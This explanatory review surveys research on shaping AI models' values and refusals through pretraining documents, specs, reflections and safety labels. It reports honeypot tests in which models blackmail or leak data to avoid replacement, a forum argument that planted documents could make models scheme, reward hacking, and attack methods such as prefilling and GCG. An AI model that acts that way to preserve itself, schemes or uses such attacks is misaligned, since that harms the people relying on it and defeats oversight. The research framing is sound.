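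The questions are also easy for a strong model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore distinguishes good conduct from bad quite clearly, but it doesn't show what a model would do in a hard case.

### Stronger evidence for adding good examples than against bad ones

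The results give weaker support to Turner's original worry. Documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by only six points on matching questions and not at all on the others, although adding them only late in training had a much larger effect on both sets. Filtering had a clearer effect, but it removed much more than stories about evil machines, including a news report on a public discussion of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore shows that text about AI affected the answers, but not which text was responsible.

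The unfiltered model's 45% is also close to the 50% that a model with no view would score. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% too, since the researchers averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position more strongly than any other model they trained, so part of its 45% may reflect the order of the options rather than their content. If so, the web left the model without a firm expectation of how AIs behave, rather than teaching it that they behave badly, and the aligned documents supplied one. That would weaken the hypothesis that ordinary web text poisons models, but it makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to add good examples.

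Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen hardly any AIs in high-stakes situations, so it had few examples to learn from. Filtering in addition to using the aligned documents improved the result by only a few more points. Maini and colleagues saw a similar pattern with actual harmful requests, where pretraining on only the most harmless pages raised the attack success rate.

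Generating a billion tokens of the documents cost about $500, compared with roughly $35,000 to train each model. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models without closing it, and afterward those with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general benchmarks. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, so their error bars cover variation in question wording but not variation between training runs. The fall from 40% to 6% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point rise from misaligned documents might be.

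### Anthropic's stories and constitution documents

Kutasov and colleagues tested descriptions in a setting where the model had to act. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, then gave it general training on chats. They trained the comparison model without the fiction. They generated the stories by showing a pretrained model Claude's constitution, followed by a prompt that introduced a story in which the AI "inhabits and embodies" it. Although the stories were plainly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other situations in the honeypot evaluations, training on them considerably reduced misconduct in those evaluations.

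This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can affect behaviour as well as predictions about behaviour. To blackmail someone in these tests, a model has to find the compromising information and then use it. None of the fiction resembled the tests closely enough to serve as practice for them.

In separate experiments, the researchers combined fiction with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% isn't comparable to the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments with transcripts, because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with only a little chat training.

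The method relied heavily on variety. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. Some documents were deliberately neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The most effective ones imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. With one diverse set of more than 300 million tokens, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling as the set grew to 350 million.

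The instructions for these documents allowed quotations from Claude as long as they fitted the constitution, so some of the documents probably demonstrated good behaviour word for word as well as describing it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for training on documents of this kind than for training on description alone.

The model also seems not to have fully taken the descriptions as being about itself. After training, its answers to "what does Claude think" differed from its answers to "what do you think". The difference persisted after further training on high-quality replies, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. In terms of the mixture formula, the documents had improved the model's picture of Claude more than they had raised the weight on being Claude.

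Another set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, was about psychological health. The characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what this is like for them. Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes mostly from humans, so an assistant with a healthy human psychology might behave well in other ways too. Adding these stories to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories were just about awkward conversations with users. The researchers are unsure whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

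The healthy boundaries in these stories may be the closest thing to refusal, but nobody measured whether models trained on the stories refused more requests for malware or scam messages.

### Could planted examples make a model distrust its makers?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), a forum post, warns that more capable models might recognise machine-written stories and articles as fabrications, and also notice what their developers had left out. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and these texts have features that could reveal their origin. For example, no other text in the training data refers to them. Earlier research had also found that models can learn to treat information differently depending on the quality of the documents it comes in.

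The post then argues that the planted documents could themselves cause self-fulfilling misalignment. A familiar character in fiction is raised by their parents on a false picture of the world, learns the truth, comes to resent the parents and rebels. A model that knows its makers trained it on invented evidence because they didn't trust it might identify with this character. Such a model would be prone to scheming, and the problem might not appear in the less capable models on which researchers test the method. The post describes itself as speculative and recommends honest training data instead.

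One commenter, apparently a member of the alignment pretraining team, replied that no experiment supports the worry. The commenter also argued that a model with no particular starting character is more likely to resent its later training than a model with a good one is to resent its earlier training, and that developers needn't deceive the model because they can tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter also cited Slocum and colleagues, who found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether a model adopted the beliefs in the document.

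The post's author agreed about telling the model, but was less convinced by Slocum and colleagues. They had also found that implanted beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world, and the author suspects that larger models might come to treat invented documents about AI in the same way. The amounts of text are very different too. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, against 11 billion in alignment pretraining. (The 11 billion covers both the aligned and the misaligned documents. Each model saw about 5.5 billion, which is still some 275 times as much.)

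A second commenter argued that during pretraining, a model probably has too little awareness of its own situation to resent anything. By the time it has enough, the documents will have served their purpose of giving reinforcement learning a good starting point. To resent them then, the model would have to remember them in detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text in its training. The author answered that real and invented documents might leave different traces during pretraining, and that the assistant could draw on these later when reasoning about how its developers made it. Synthetic maths problems wouldn't cause the same trouble, because they make no claims about the world.

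Made-up news reports are the riskiest kind of text because they present invented events as real, and Tice and colleagues used some. One gives the date of an experiment at a "NovaAI Safety Lab" in San Francisco and describes what the researchers observed. An openly fictional story doesn't deceive anyone, nor does an article that accurately reports what a developer wants its assistant to do. RefuseWeb's dialogues are also synthetic, but a dialogue in which someone refuses to write malware isn't a claim that the conversation took place.

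Anthropic's 14 million tokens of fiction reduced misconduct without being presented as fact, so being honest may not make such training much less effective. A developer who wanted to describe refusals could use stories like the one about Marek and label them as fiction written for training. The second commenter suggested going further and giving extra weight to real documents that might make a model more cooperative, but suspected that there aren't enough of them.

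## The case for describing first and demonstrating afterwards

Models trained on descriptions of AI behaviour in pretraining or midtraining are usually trained on demonstrations later, in post-training. Some researchers think a demonstration teaches a model what an assistant does but not why, and that the earlier descriptions can supply the reason. The reason affects how the model handles requests unlike any in its training.

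### What a refusal leaves open

If a developer trains a model on a thousand transcripts in which an assistant refuses to write phishing emails, malware and forged invoices, the model could learn that assistants avoid certain words, that they obey the company that made them, or that they prevent harm. All three explanations fit the transcripts equally well but predict different responses to new requests.

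| New request | Avoid certain words | Obey the company | Prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I tell whether an email asking for my password is fake?" | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| A phishing email that the user calls "a friendly account reminder" | Helps | Refuses, if company policy covers it | Refuses |
| The company itself wants letters that trick pensioners into paying for nothing | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

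Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of the problem:

p(reason | transcripts) ∝ p(reason) × p(transcripts | reason)

If every reason makes the transcripts equally likely, the second factor is the same for each reason, and the reasons' relative weights don't change. A model that starts with a weight of 0.6 on "avoid certain words" still has 0.6 after a thousand transcripts. Descriptions can change the first factor before training on the transcripts begins. Training may not follow Bayes' rule, but this picture matches the informal argument for training on descriptions first in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026).

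Models trained on refusals sometimes learn to refuse harmless requests too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock opening, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They fine-tuned base models on 256 of these examples along with 1,024 ordinary ones, then tested them on harmless questions that sound harmful, similar to "How do I blow up a balloon?" On one test set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of these questions after training on complete refusals and 71% after training on the reasons alone. It complied with 2% of the openly harmful requests in one set after either kind of training. In another set, it complied with 2% after training on complete refusals and 6% after training on the reasons alone.

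In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the stock opening only when the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when no reply had the opening. The drops for "drug", "steal" and "kill" were smaller. Each test had only 50 questions, so the fall from 82% to 76% for "kill" amounts to three questions. The drop for "money" was the largest, from 60% to 36%, but the share of money questions answered also fell to 42% when the researchers chose any of the other words, so the effect wasn't entirely specific to the chosen word.

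Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons did almost as much damage as a stock refusal. This suggests that a fixed opening causes much of the damage even when it isn't a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a related problem with the harmless wording that remains when the openly harmful parts of a request are removed. For the phishing request, that might be "Write an email from First County Bank". In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this kind of wording than the harmless requests they accepted.

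Good behaviour other than refusal can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?"

### From specification to conversations

Kim and Kim put the reasons in the replies. Li and colleagues put them in documents that the model reads beforehand. Their method, Model Spec Midtraining, has four steps:

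1. Write a Model Spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave and, in most versions, why.
2. Generate a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss what the spec says.
3. Train the model on these documents as ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the spec describes.

The demonstrations come after midtraining, in SFT, whereas Maini and colleagues put refusal dialogues into the pretraining text. Success with this method is therefore little evidence about whether demonstrated refusals belong in pretraining, and if anything suggests that they can be left until SFT.

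One reason Kutasov and colleagues give for this division is that a pretrained model has learned most of its facts from documents and learns from chats mainly how to use them. If a fact about the assistant first appears in a chat, the model might learn the fact, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. The researchers also hoped that a model with a full picture of Claude's character would take on the whole character after fine-tuning on only some of its traits.

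### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an assistant on conversations in which it states opinions about cheese, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because they like American things, or for no deeper reason.

The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. In one, the preferences came from a belief that good things should be affordable, and in the other, from a fondness for America. They midtrained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

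The models learned different values. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, topics that had not appeared in the conversations. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but then given only general fine-tuning, without the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the released materials allowed. They wanted to know whether documents and conversations achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, so they calculated

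interaction = T(documents + cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value. Six models and two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. Even the clear effects were inconsistent. Mistral Nemo had the largest one for affordability and none for America, while Llama had the largest for America and none for affordability. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

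Each result came from a single training run, so some of this inconsistency may be noise. Still, the documents often seem to have changed the models' values directly, and the conversations didn't reliably add to the change. The original pair of models is a striking example, but it doesn't establish how often such results occur.

The same researchers got a much clearer result from their own experiment with trading ships. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. In tests where these led to different choices, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose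 profit 92% of the time.

### Results on blackmail and leaks

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their tests, a model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. As in Anthropic's honeypots, nobody asks the model for anything harmful, so the tests don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests.

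The spec was fairly specific to this problem. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The conversations were much further from the tests, since each had only a single exchange and no tools. Some versions also included the assistant's written reasoning before its reply.

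These are the average misalignment rates, with figures in brackets from Baines and colleagues, who tested the original and released models again:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents or conversations | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then conversations without reasoning | below 48% | below 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

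The third row has only upper limits because the announcement of the results doesn't give this version's rates, only that it beat conversations with reasoning on both models. If documents can replace training on written reasoning, developers may find it easier to keep a model's reasoning informative for people who monitor it.

The announcement also doesn't give rates for training only on documents or only on conversations without reasoning. It says only that neither documents nor conversations alone come close to the combined result. This is plainly true of conversations for Qwen2.5, since adding documents took the rate from 48% to 5%. It is more debatable for Qwen3, because conversations with reasoning had already brought the rate down to 14%, and in the repeat measurements adding documents lowered it by only about 3 more points.

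Whether the two kinds of text complement each other depends on how well documents work alone. On Qwen2.5, conversations lowered the rate by 20 points and the combination lowered it by 63, so the combination exceeds the sum of the separate effects if documents alone leave the rate above 25%. On Qwen3, documents alone would have to leave it above 47%, which is barely better than no training. The case for complementary roles is therefore much stronger on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the documents may have had much the same effect as the written reasoning.

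Google DeepMind found a similar but weaker pattern with Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers midtrained the model on documents that described Gemini's good traits, and fine-tuned it on chats that showed them. The chats improved results on all four safety tests, one of which checked whether the model resists a user who tries to get a delusion confirmed. The documents improved most of the results, often adding to the gain from the chats.

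Getting any benefit from the documents took weeks of work, and early versions badly damaged the model's general abilities. Some midtrained models could list the traits long before they reliably showed them in conversation. That fits the idea that a model gains knowledge from documents and learns to use it from chats, but it also means a model's account of its own values is poor evidence that the method has worked.

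### Did the description have to come first?

A commenter on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that a model should read about its spec before it has any concept of itself, so that it learns the spec as a fact about who it is. A model that already has an identity might instead conclude that its trainers want to see certain traits and act as if it had them.

One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally does come first, on a base model that hasn't yet been trained to identify as Llama. For the company email tests, however, they midtrained models that were already instruction-tuned, to see whether the method would work on production models. The largest safety gains therefore came from models that had been trained on many demonstrations before the documents. The gains still hold, and they are encouraging for anyone who wants to improve a finished model, but they aren't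 evidence that descriptions must come before all demonstrations. Testing the order would require training two models on the same documents and conversations in opposite orders.

### How much data the documents save

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. These reductions don't count the documents themselves, and they come from one training run at each size. They matter most when good conversations are expensive, for instance because experts have to check them.

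When trained on enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment whether or not it had been trained on the documents. The test can't distinguish between models at that level, so the documents might still help in harder situations, or a lot of training on reasoning might make them unnecessary. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used different documents and found that their effects tended to disappear after reasoning training.

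### Bare rules, explained rules and detailed rules

If descriptions work by giving reasons, a spec that explains its rules should do better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. They made the second and third equally long and used the same amount of training data for all three.

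Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) reused the explained and detailed specs, adding a chapter on helpfulness to each. They trained a different model, Qwen 3.6-27B, without midtraining documents. The model wrote its own training replies with the spec in context, then learned to produce them without the spec. The explained and detailed specs performed about equally well, while a version with only the principles' titles did worse.

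Their tests included AgentHarm, which does measure refusal, because it gives a model tools and harmful tasks to carry out. The explained spec lowered the score for carrying out such tasks from 22.6 to 14.8, without lowering the score on harmless ones. A spec without the chapter on helpfulness reduced misalignment the most, but the score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

Together, these comparisons favour detailed specs over brief ones more clearly than they favour reasons over rules. Subrules can also rule out wrong explanations. For example, a subrule to help people recognise phishing emails is incompatible with "avoid certain words", even if it doesn't mention harm. Reasons should have the advantage in situations that no subrule covers, and the results on policy misuse partly support this.

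### When demonstrations contradict the description

Real training data contains mistakes, and some of its demonstrations will conflict with the documents the model was trained on. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the dispatch decisions (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one in the documents. The model trained on documents about the charter then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the model trained on documents about profit chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

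The earlier formula makes this apparently very weak effect of midtraining less surprising. The other 98% of the decisions fitted both motives equally well, so they provided no evidence about which one was right. The 164 replacements were the only informative examples, and all of them supported the same motive, which should be enough to change even a strong initial belief.

The follow-up to the email tests is more worrying. There, the remaining conversations unambiguously showed the assistant following the spec, yet replacing 2% of them with replies that violated it still raised the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%. The documents gave some protection, since the rate without them was 65%. But with 20% bad replies, the model trained on the documents was back at 67%, as if it had had no safety training. Qwen3 was more robust and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the replies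 were bad.

A description can also fail when it offers an unusual explanation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents written to depict a world where people had come to see reward hacking as useful for AI safety. In one storyline, Anthropic trains models to exploit flawed reward specifications so that it can find the flaws. This innocent explanation could have kept a model that learned to reward hack from concluding that it was a badly behaved AI in general. According to the paper's full title, the documents did not protect models against this wider misalignment. Refusal may be an easier case, because the explanation that assistants refuse in order to prevent harm matches what models have already read about why people refuse things.

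Better demonstrations could also make the reason for a refusal clear without any documents. Zhang and colleagues build their training tasks in matched pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether the assistant has proper authorisation. In a pair about phishing, a bank's security team might ask for a mock phishing email to train staff, and a stranger might then ask for the same email. An assistant that helps the first and refuses the second can't be refusing just because the request contains certain words.

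Their method reduced misalignment in similar email tests from 79.1% to 3.8%, although many parts of it besides the pairs could be responsible. Pairs also rule out only the explanations that the developer has thought of. To distinguish "obey the company" from "prevent harm", the developer would need transcripts in which the assistant refuses a harmful request from the company itself, whereas a document can state that the assistant would refuse and explain why.

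## The case for reflections in the model's own voice

Two recent methods attach short value judgments, called reflections, to ordinary pretraining documents, so that the model learns to assess what it has just read. The added text neither shows an assistant refusing nor describes AI systems that refuse. Minder and colleagues write their reflections as first-person comments by the future assistant. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind *Model Spec Midtraining*, use labels of a few words.

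### A web page with a comment in it

This invented page has a reflection in the style of Minder and colleagues, in italics:

> The bank emails did best on Fridays. People were tired, so a line about a locked account got them typing before they'd looked at the address. Pensioners were the easiest.
>
> *I notice that the emails went out on Fridays because tired people don't check the address. That exploits a weakness instead of giving anyone a reason (3.4), and what follows is theft (2.7). Singling out pensioners makes it worse (5.2).*
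>
> By spring I had three more banks on the list.

The numbers refer to three of the 35 articles in a constitution that the researchers wrote with help from AI models, taking inspiration from Anthropic's. The three cover manipulation, serious wrongdoing such as fraud, and the protection of vulnerable people.

A language model wrote the reflections with the constitution in its prompt. It saw each page only up to a randomly chosen point, where the researchers inserted its reflection. They instructed it to start from a detail in the page, explain what was ethically at stake instead of summarising, and distinguish text that encourages harm from text that reports it. A recipe or a product listing needed only one short sentence noting that nothing was wrong. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

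About 10% of documents received a reflection. These were all the pages that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored 3 or higher for harm, plus an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model wouldn't see moral comments only on harmful pages. The classifier had many false positives here too. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 pages with the top score, it gave only 2.7% of them that score and rated 61% harmless. These errors matter less than they did for RefuseWeb, where the language model had to turn each flagged page into a harmful request, because a reflection can just note that the page is harmless.

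A special marker comes before each reflection and later opens the assistant's turn in chats. The researchers left the marker out of the loss so the model doesn't learn to interrupt web pages with comments. They also hid each reflection from the rest of its page, so the model learns to continue the page as if the reflection weren't there. It still learns to predict the phishing story, but as someone else's writing.

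### From judging to refusing

Nobody in the phishing story asks the assistant for anything, so the reflection isn't a refusal. The case for expecting it to help with refusals depends on a similarity between two probabilities:

- in pretraining, p(reflection | page so far, marker)
- in deployment, p(reply | request, marker)

In both cases, the model reads some text, reaches the marker and writes as the assistant. If it has learned to assess the preceding text when it reaches the marker, it should assess a request for a phishing email in a similar way, and "this is a way to steal from people" is most of the reason to refuse. To act on a description of a well-behaved AI, the model must also apply that description to itself.

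A model could condemn phishing and still write a phishing email, so post-training has to turn the judgment into a refusal. It also has to make the assistant the same character that wrote the reflections, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They fine-tuned every model, including those pretrained without reflections, on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which started from safety prompts. The language model that generated the reflections also generated the replies, writing in the first person and citing the constitution. All the models therefore saw demonstrated refusals, and the experiment measures what reflections add to those refusals.

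The reflections seemed to make little difference until after post-training. The researchers' ConstitutionEval test describes a situation and offers four actions, one of which fits the constitution. Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout pretraining scored 52.1%, against 49.3% for one trained on ordinary text, a difference that could be chance. After identical post-training, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%.

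The researchers also traced values from pretraining to the assistant more directly. They removed from post-training every conversation that cited a particular article, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. The model with early reflections still cited it at 21% of the usual rate on average. The ordinary model, which had never seen the article, never cited it.

It is less clear what binding requires. In an earlier forum post on 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that the marker was crucial. Reflections cut the attack success rate by about 60% when pretraining and chats used the same marker, even with standard post-training conversations, but the rate was slightly higher than without reflections when the markers differed. The later paper found that matching the marker made little difference, while replies in the style of the reflections had a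 large effect on choices in moral dilemmas.

Those replies also made every model harder to attack. At the smaller size, attack success rates averaged 35% to 44% with standard replies and 14% to 19% with matching ones. The change in post-training therefore had a much larger effect than any difference in pretraining.

### What starting later costs

The forum post reports that models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with reflections from the start, had a mean attack success rate of 1.7% across five sets of attacks. This was 63% below the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 4.6% and a fall of about three percentage points. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining made the model less safe than adding them from the start, but still slightly safer than the baseline.

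The full paper overturns the result on timing. Models with reflections still resisted attacks better than those without, but reflections introduced only at the end worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, at both model sizes. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. The paper uses eight sets of attacks and, for most of them, counts an attack as successful if any of five replies is harmful. This measure is stricter, so the rates aren't comparable with the 1.7%.

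Late reflections did worse than early ones on tests of values, which don't measure refusal. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The larger model with early reflections chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, while late reflections brought no improvement. Early reflections also beat late ones by about 14 points on the hardest ConstitutionEval questions. The early and late models trained on the same reflections, so timing is a plausible cause of the difference.

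These advantages were much smaller in the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Early reflections beat ordinary text by only about 2 points on the dilemmas, and late reflections by about 7 points on the hard questions. The researchers take this difference as a sign that early reflections matter more in larger models. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes, with one training run for each version. Early reflections also didn't help with every kind of dilemma. The ordinary model did best when the risky option was to resist correction by humans.

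Starting early didn't make refusals harder to remove, either. After further training on chemistry texts, plain harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. When the researchers removed the direction in the models' internal activity that controls refusal, the models with reflections lost the most resistance to attack. Those with early reflections still kept their lead on the tests of values.

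### A safety label every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues divide each document into segments of up to 100 words and have a small classifier label each one. A harmless segment gets "Safe", while the phishing page would get something like "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts", followed by the end-of-text marker. In post-training, they also add labels to the assistant's replies, starting with a label for the user's request. The finished model labels its own reply as it writes and is trained to stop after "Unsafe".

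These reflections give no reasons and never use "I". They are in the model's own voice only because the model later writes them about its own words. Stopping also isn't quite the same as refusing. In one published example, an attacker supplies the start of an answer about breaking into a car. The model adds a nonsensical sentence about parts, labels it unsafe and stops without explaining itself to the user.

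The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Nearly all plain harmful requests failed even against the baseline, so the researchers turned to attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful reply and the model has to continue. In a GCG attack, an algorithm searches for a string of gibberish that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful replies, with GCG run on two sets of requests:

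| Labels in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Labels used only in pretraining did not help, and the model did much worse on AdvBench with them. Post-training labels produced most of the improvement. Adding labels to pretraining as well stopped about 40% to 80% of the attacks that still succeeded. One reason is that the model with labels in both stages was better at recognising unsafe replies, identifying 91% of them, against 80% for the model with labels only in post-training.

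Before any post-training, labels reduced the base model's harmful continuations from 9.9% to 2.9%. Ordinary post-training apparently failed to preserve this benefit, which fits the idea that the assistant must be tied to what the model learned earlier. The model with labels was about as helpful as the baseline on ordinary requests, so the gains didn't come from refusing everything.

The researchers also wanted to show that removing harmful text isn't enough. They trained very small models on text about invented drugs, where the harmful act was to name a drug that causes a dangerous effect. They removed all text that went from a dangerous effect to its drug, but kept text that went from drugs to their effects. The model could still infer the drug from the effect, and prefilling got it to name a dangerous drug 31% of the time. Adding labels to the same pretraining data lowered this to 8%. With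 labels only in post-training, the figure was 44%, because the attacker could start the reply with a false "Safe" label. In this small artificial setting, at least, practice with labels during pretraining made the model much more resistant to prefilling.

How well the protection works depends on who controls the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can add a few of its own labelled examples to a customer's data and make every reply start with a label. With both precautions, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on maths and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The rates were about 21% and 80% without them, as when someone downloads the model.

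### Would any added safety text work as well?

Reflections add machine-written text, moral vocabulary and extra attention to harmful subjects, and any of these might make a model safer without teaching it to assess what it reads. Minder and colleagues tested some of these explanations with 1.7-billion-parameter models.

One version replaced the reflections with short summaries of the documents. Another kept the reflections' substance and citations but put them in the third person. Both models scored close to the ordinary model on ConstitutionEval and were only slightly harder to attack. If extra text or moral commentary were enough, they should have done about as well as the model with first-person reflections.

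The third-person result is the best evidence that voice matters, but the post-training replies were in the first person, so first-person reflections also matched them better in style. The differences were also small. On ConstitutionEval, where guessing scores 25%, the ordinary model scored 26% and the model with standard reflections scored 37%.

A third version used first-person reasons for refusing instead of general moral comments. It did better on the dilemmas but worse on ConstitutionEval and against attacks. If the result holds in larger models, making reflections more like refusals is not a good way to increase refusals.

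Two further controls would help. One would shuffle the reflections, so that each page has a comment written for a different page. The model would see the same moral language in the same voice after the same marker, but couldn't learn to assess the page from it. If shuffled reflections worked as well as matched ones, learning to assess pages would not explain the effect. The other control would test the label method in the same way, by shuffling the "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels. Li, Tang and colleagues varied how often labels appeared, and labels every 100 words worked best. However, they changed the spacing in post-training at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

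Both groups tested SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues pretrained partly on refusal dialogues, but Minder and colleagues warn that this comparison with demonstrated refusals isn't matched for data. They estimate that SafeLM was pretrained on about ten times as many tokens as their model, from a different corpus. (The 600 billion tokens listed on SafeLM's page would make it six times.) In the forum post, their model was about as safe as SafeLM or safer, but slightly less safe when the two models' post-training data was more similar.

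In the full paper, SafeLM had a lower attack success rate than the models with reflections, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice their rate. With the researchers' own post-training, SafeLM's base model refused only 17% of harmless requests and was easier to attack. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore seems to come from its original instruction tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of its refusal dialogues. To compare the two kinds of text, researchers would have to train one model with refusal dialogues and another with the same amount of reflections, and keep the other pretraining data and the post-training the same.

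## When a described behaviour becomes the model's own

A story or article about an AI that declines requests can make a model refuse only through out-of-context reasoning, unlike a refusal dialogue or a reflection. People who favour descriptions expect this to happen often, but people who favour demonstrations doubt it. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, mostly with behaviour that has little to do with refusal.

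### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wanted to know whether a model could read about a safety test during training and later use that knowledge to pass it. They studied a toy version with seven invented chatbots, each with a simple task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives the international calling code for a country when given its name. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the behaviour. They then named Pangolin in a prompt containing an ordinary question and checked whether the model replied in German. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

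The first attempt failed. The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each description, and it then performed the right task at most 6% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. It had scored 2% before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%.

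In some runs, the training data also included descriptions of three other chatbots and examples of them showing the described behaviour, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict what a chatbot does. These examples improved the score on the seven test chatbots only when combined with paraphrases, which helped even without the examples.

A harder version of the test left the chatbot's name out of the prompt. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's AI assistant. The model had to combine two facts that never appeared together in the documents. The best average score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, although GPT-3 models answered most questions in German with one version of the prompt.

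Larger models did better in both versions. Even the smallest models learned to recall a description when asked about the chatbot, but they had trouble acting on it. This was partly because small models were worse at the tasks themselves, as they also did worse than larger models when the prompt contained the description.

Berglund and colleagues also found that a description can guide later reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-7B on the descriptions, then rewarded it for film reviews according to the formula

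R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, 0 otherwise)

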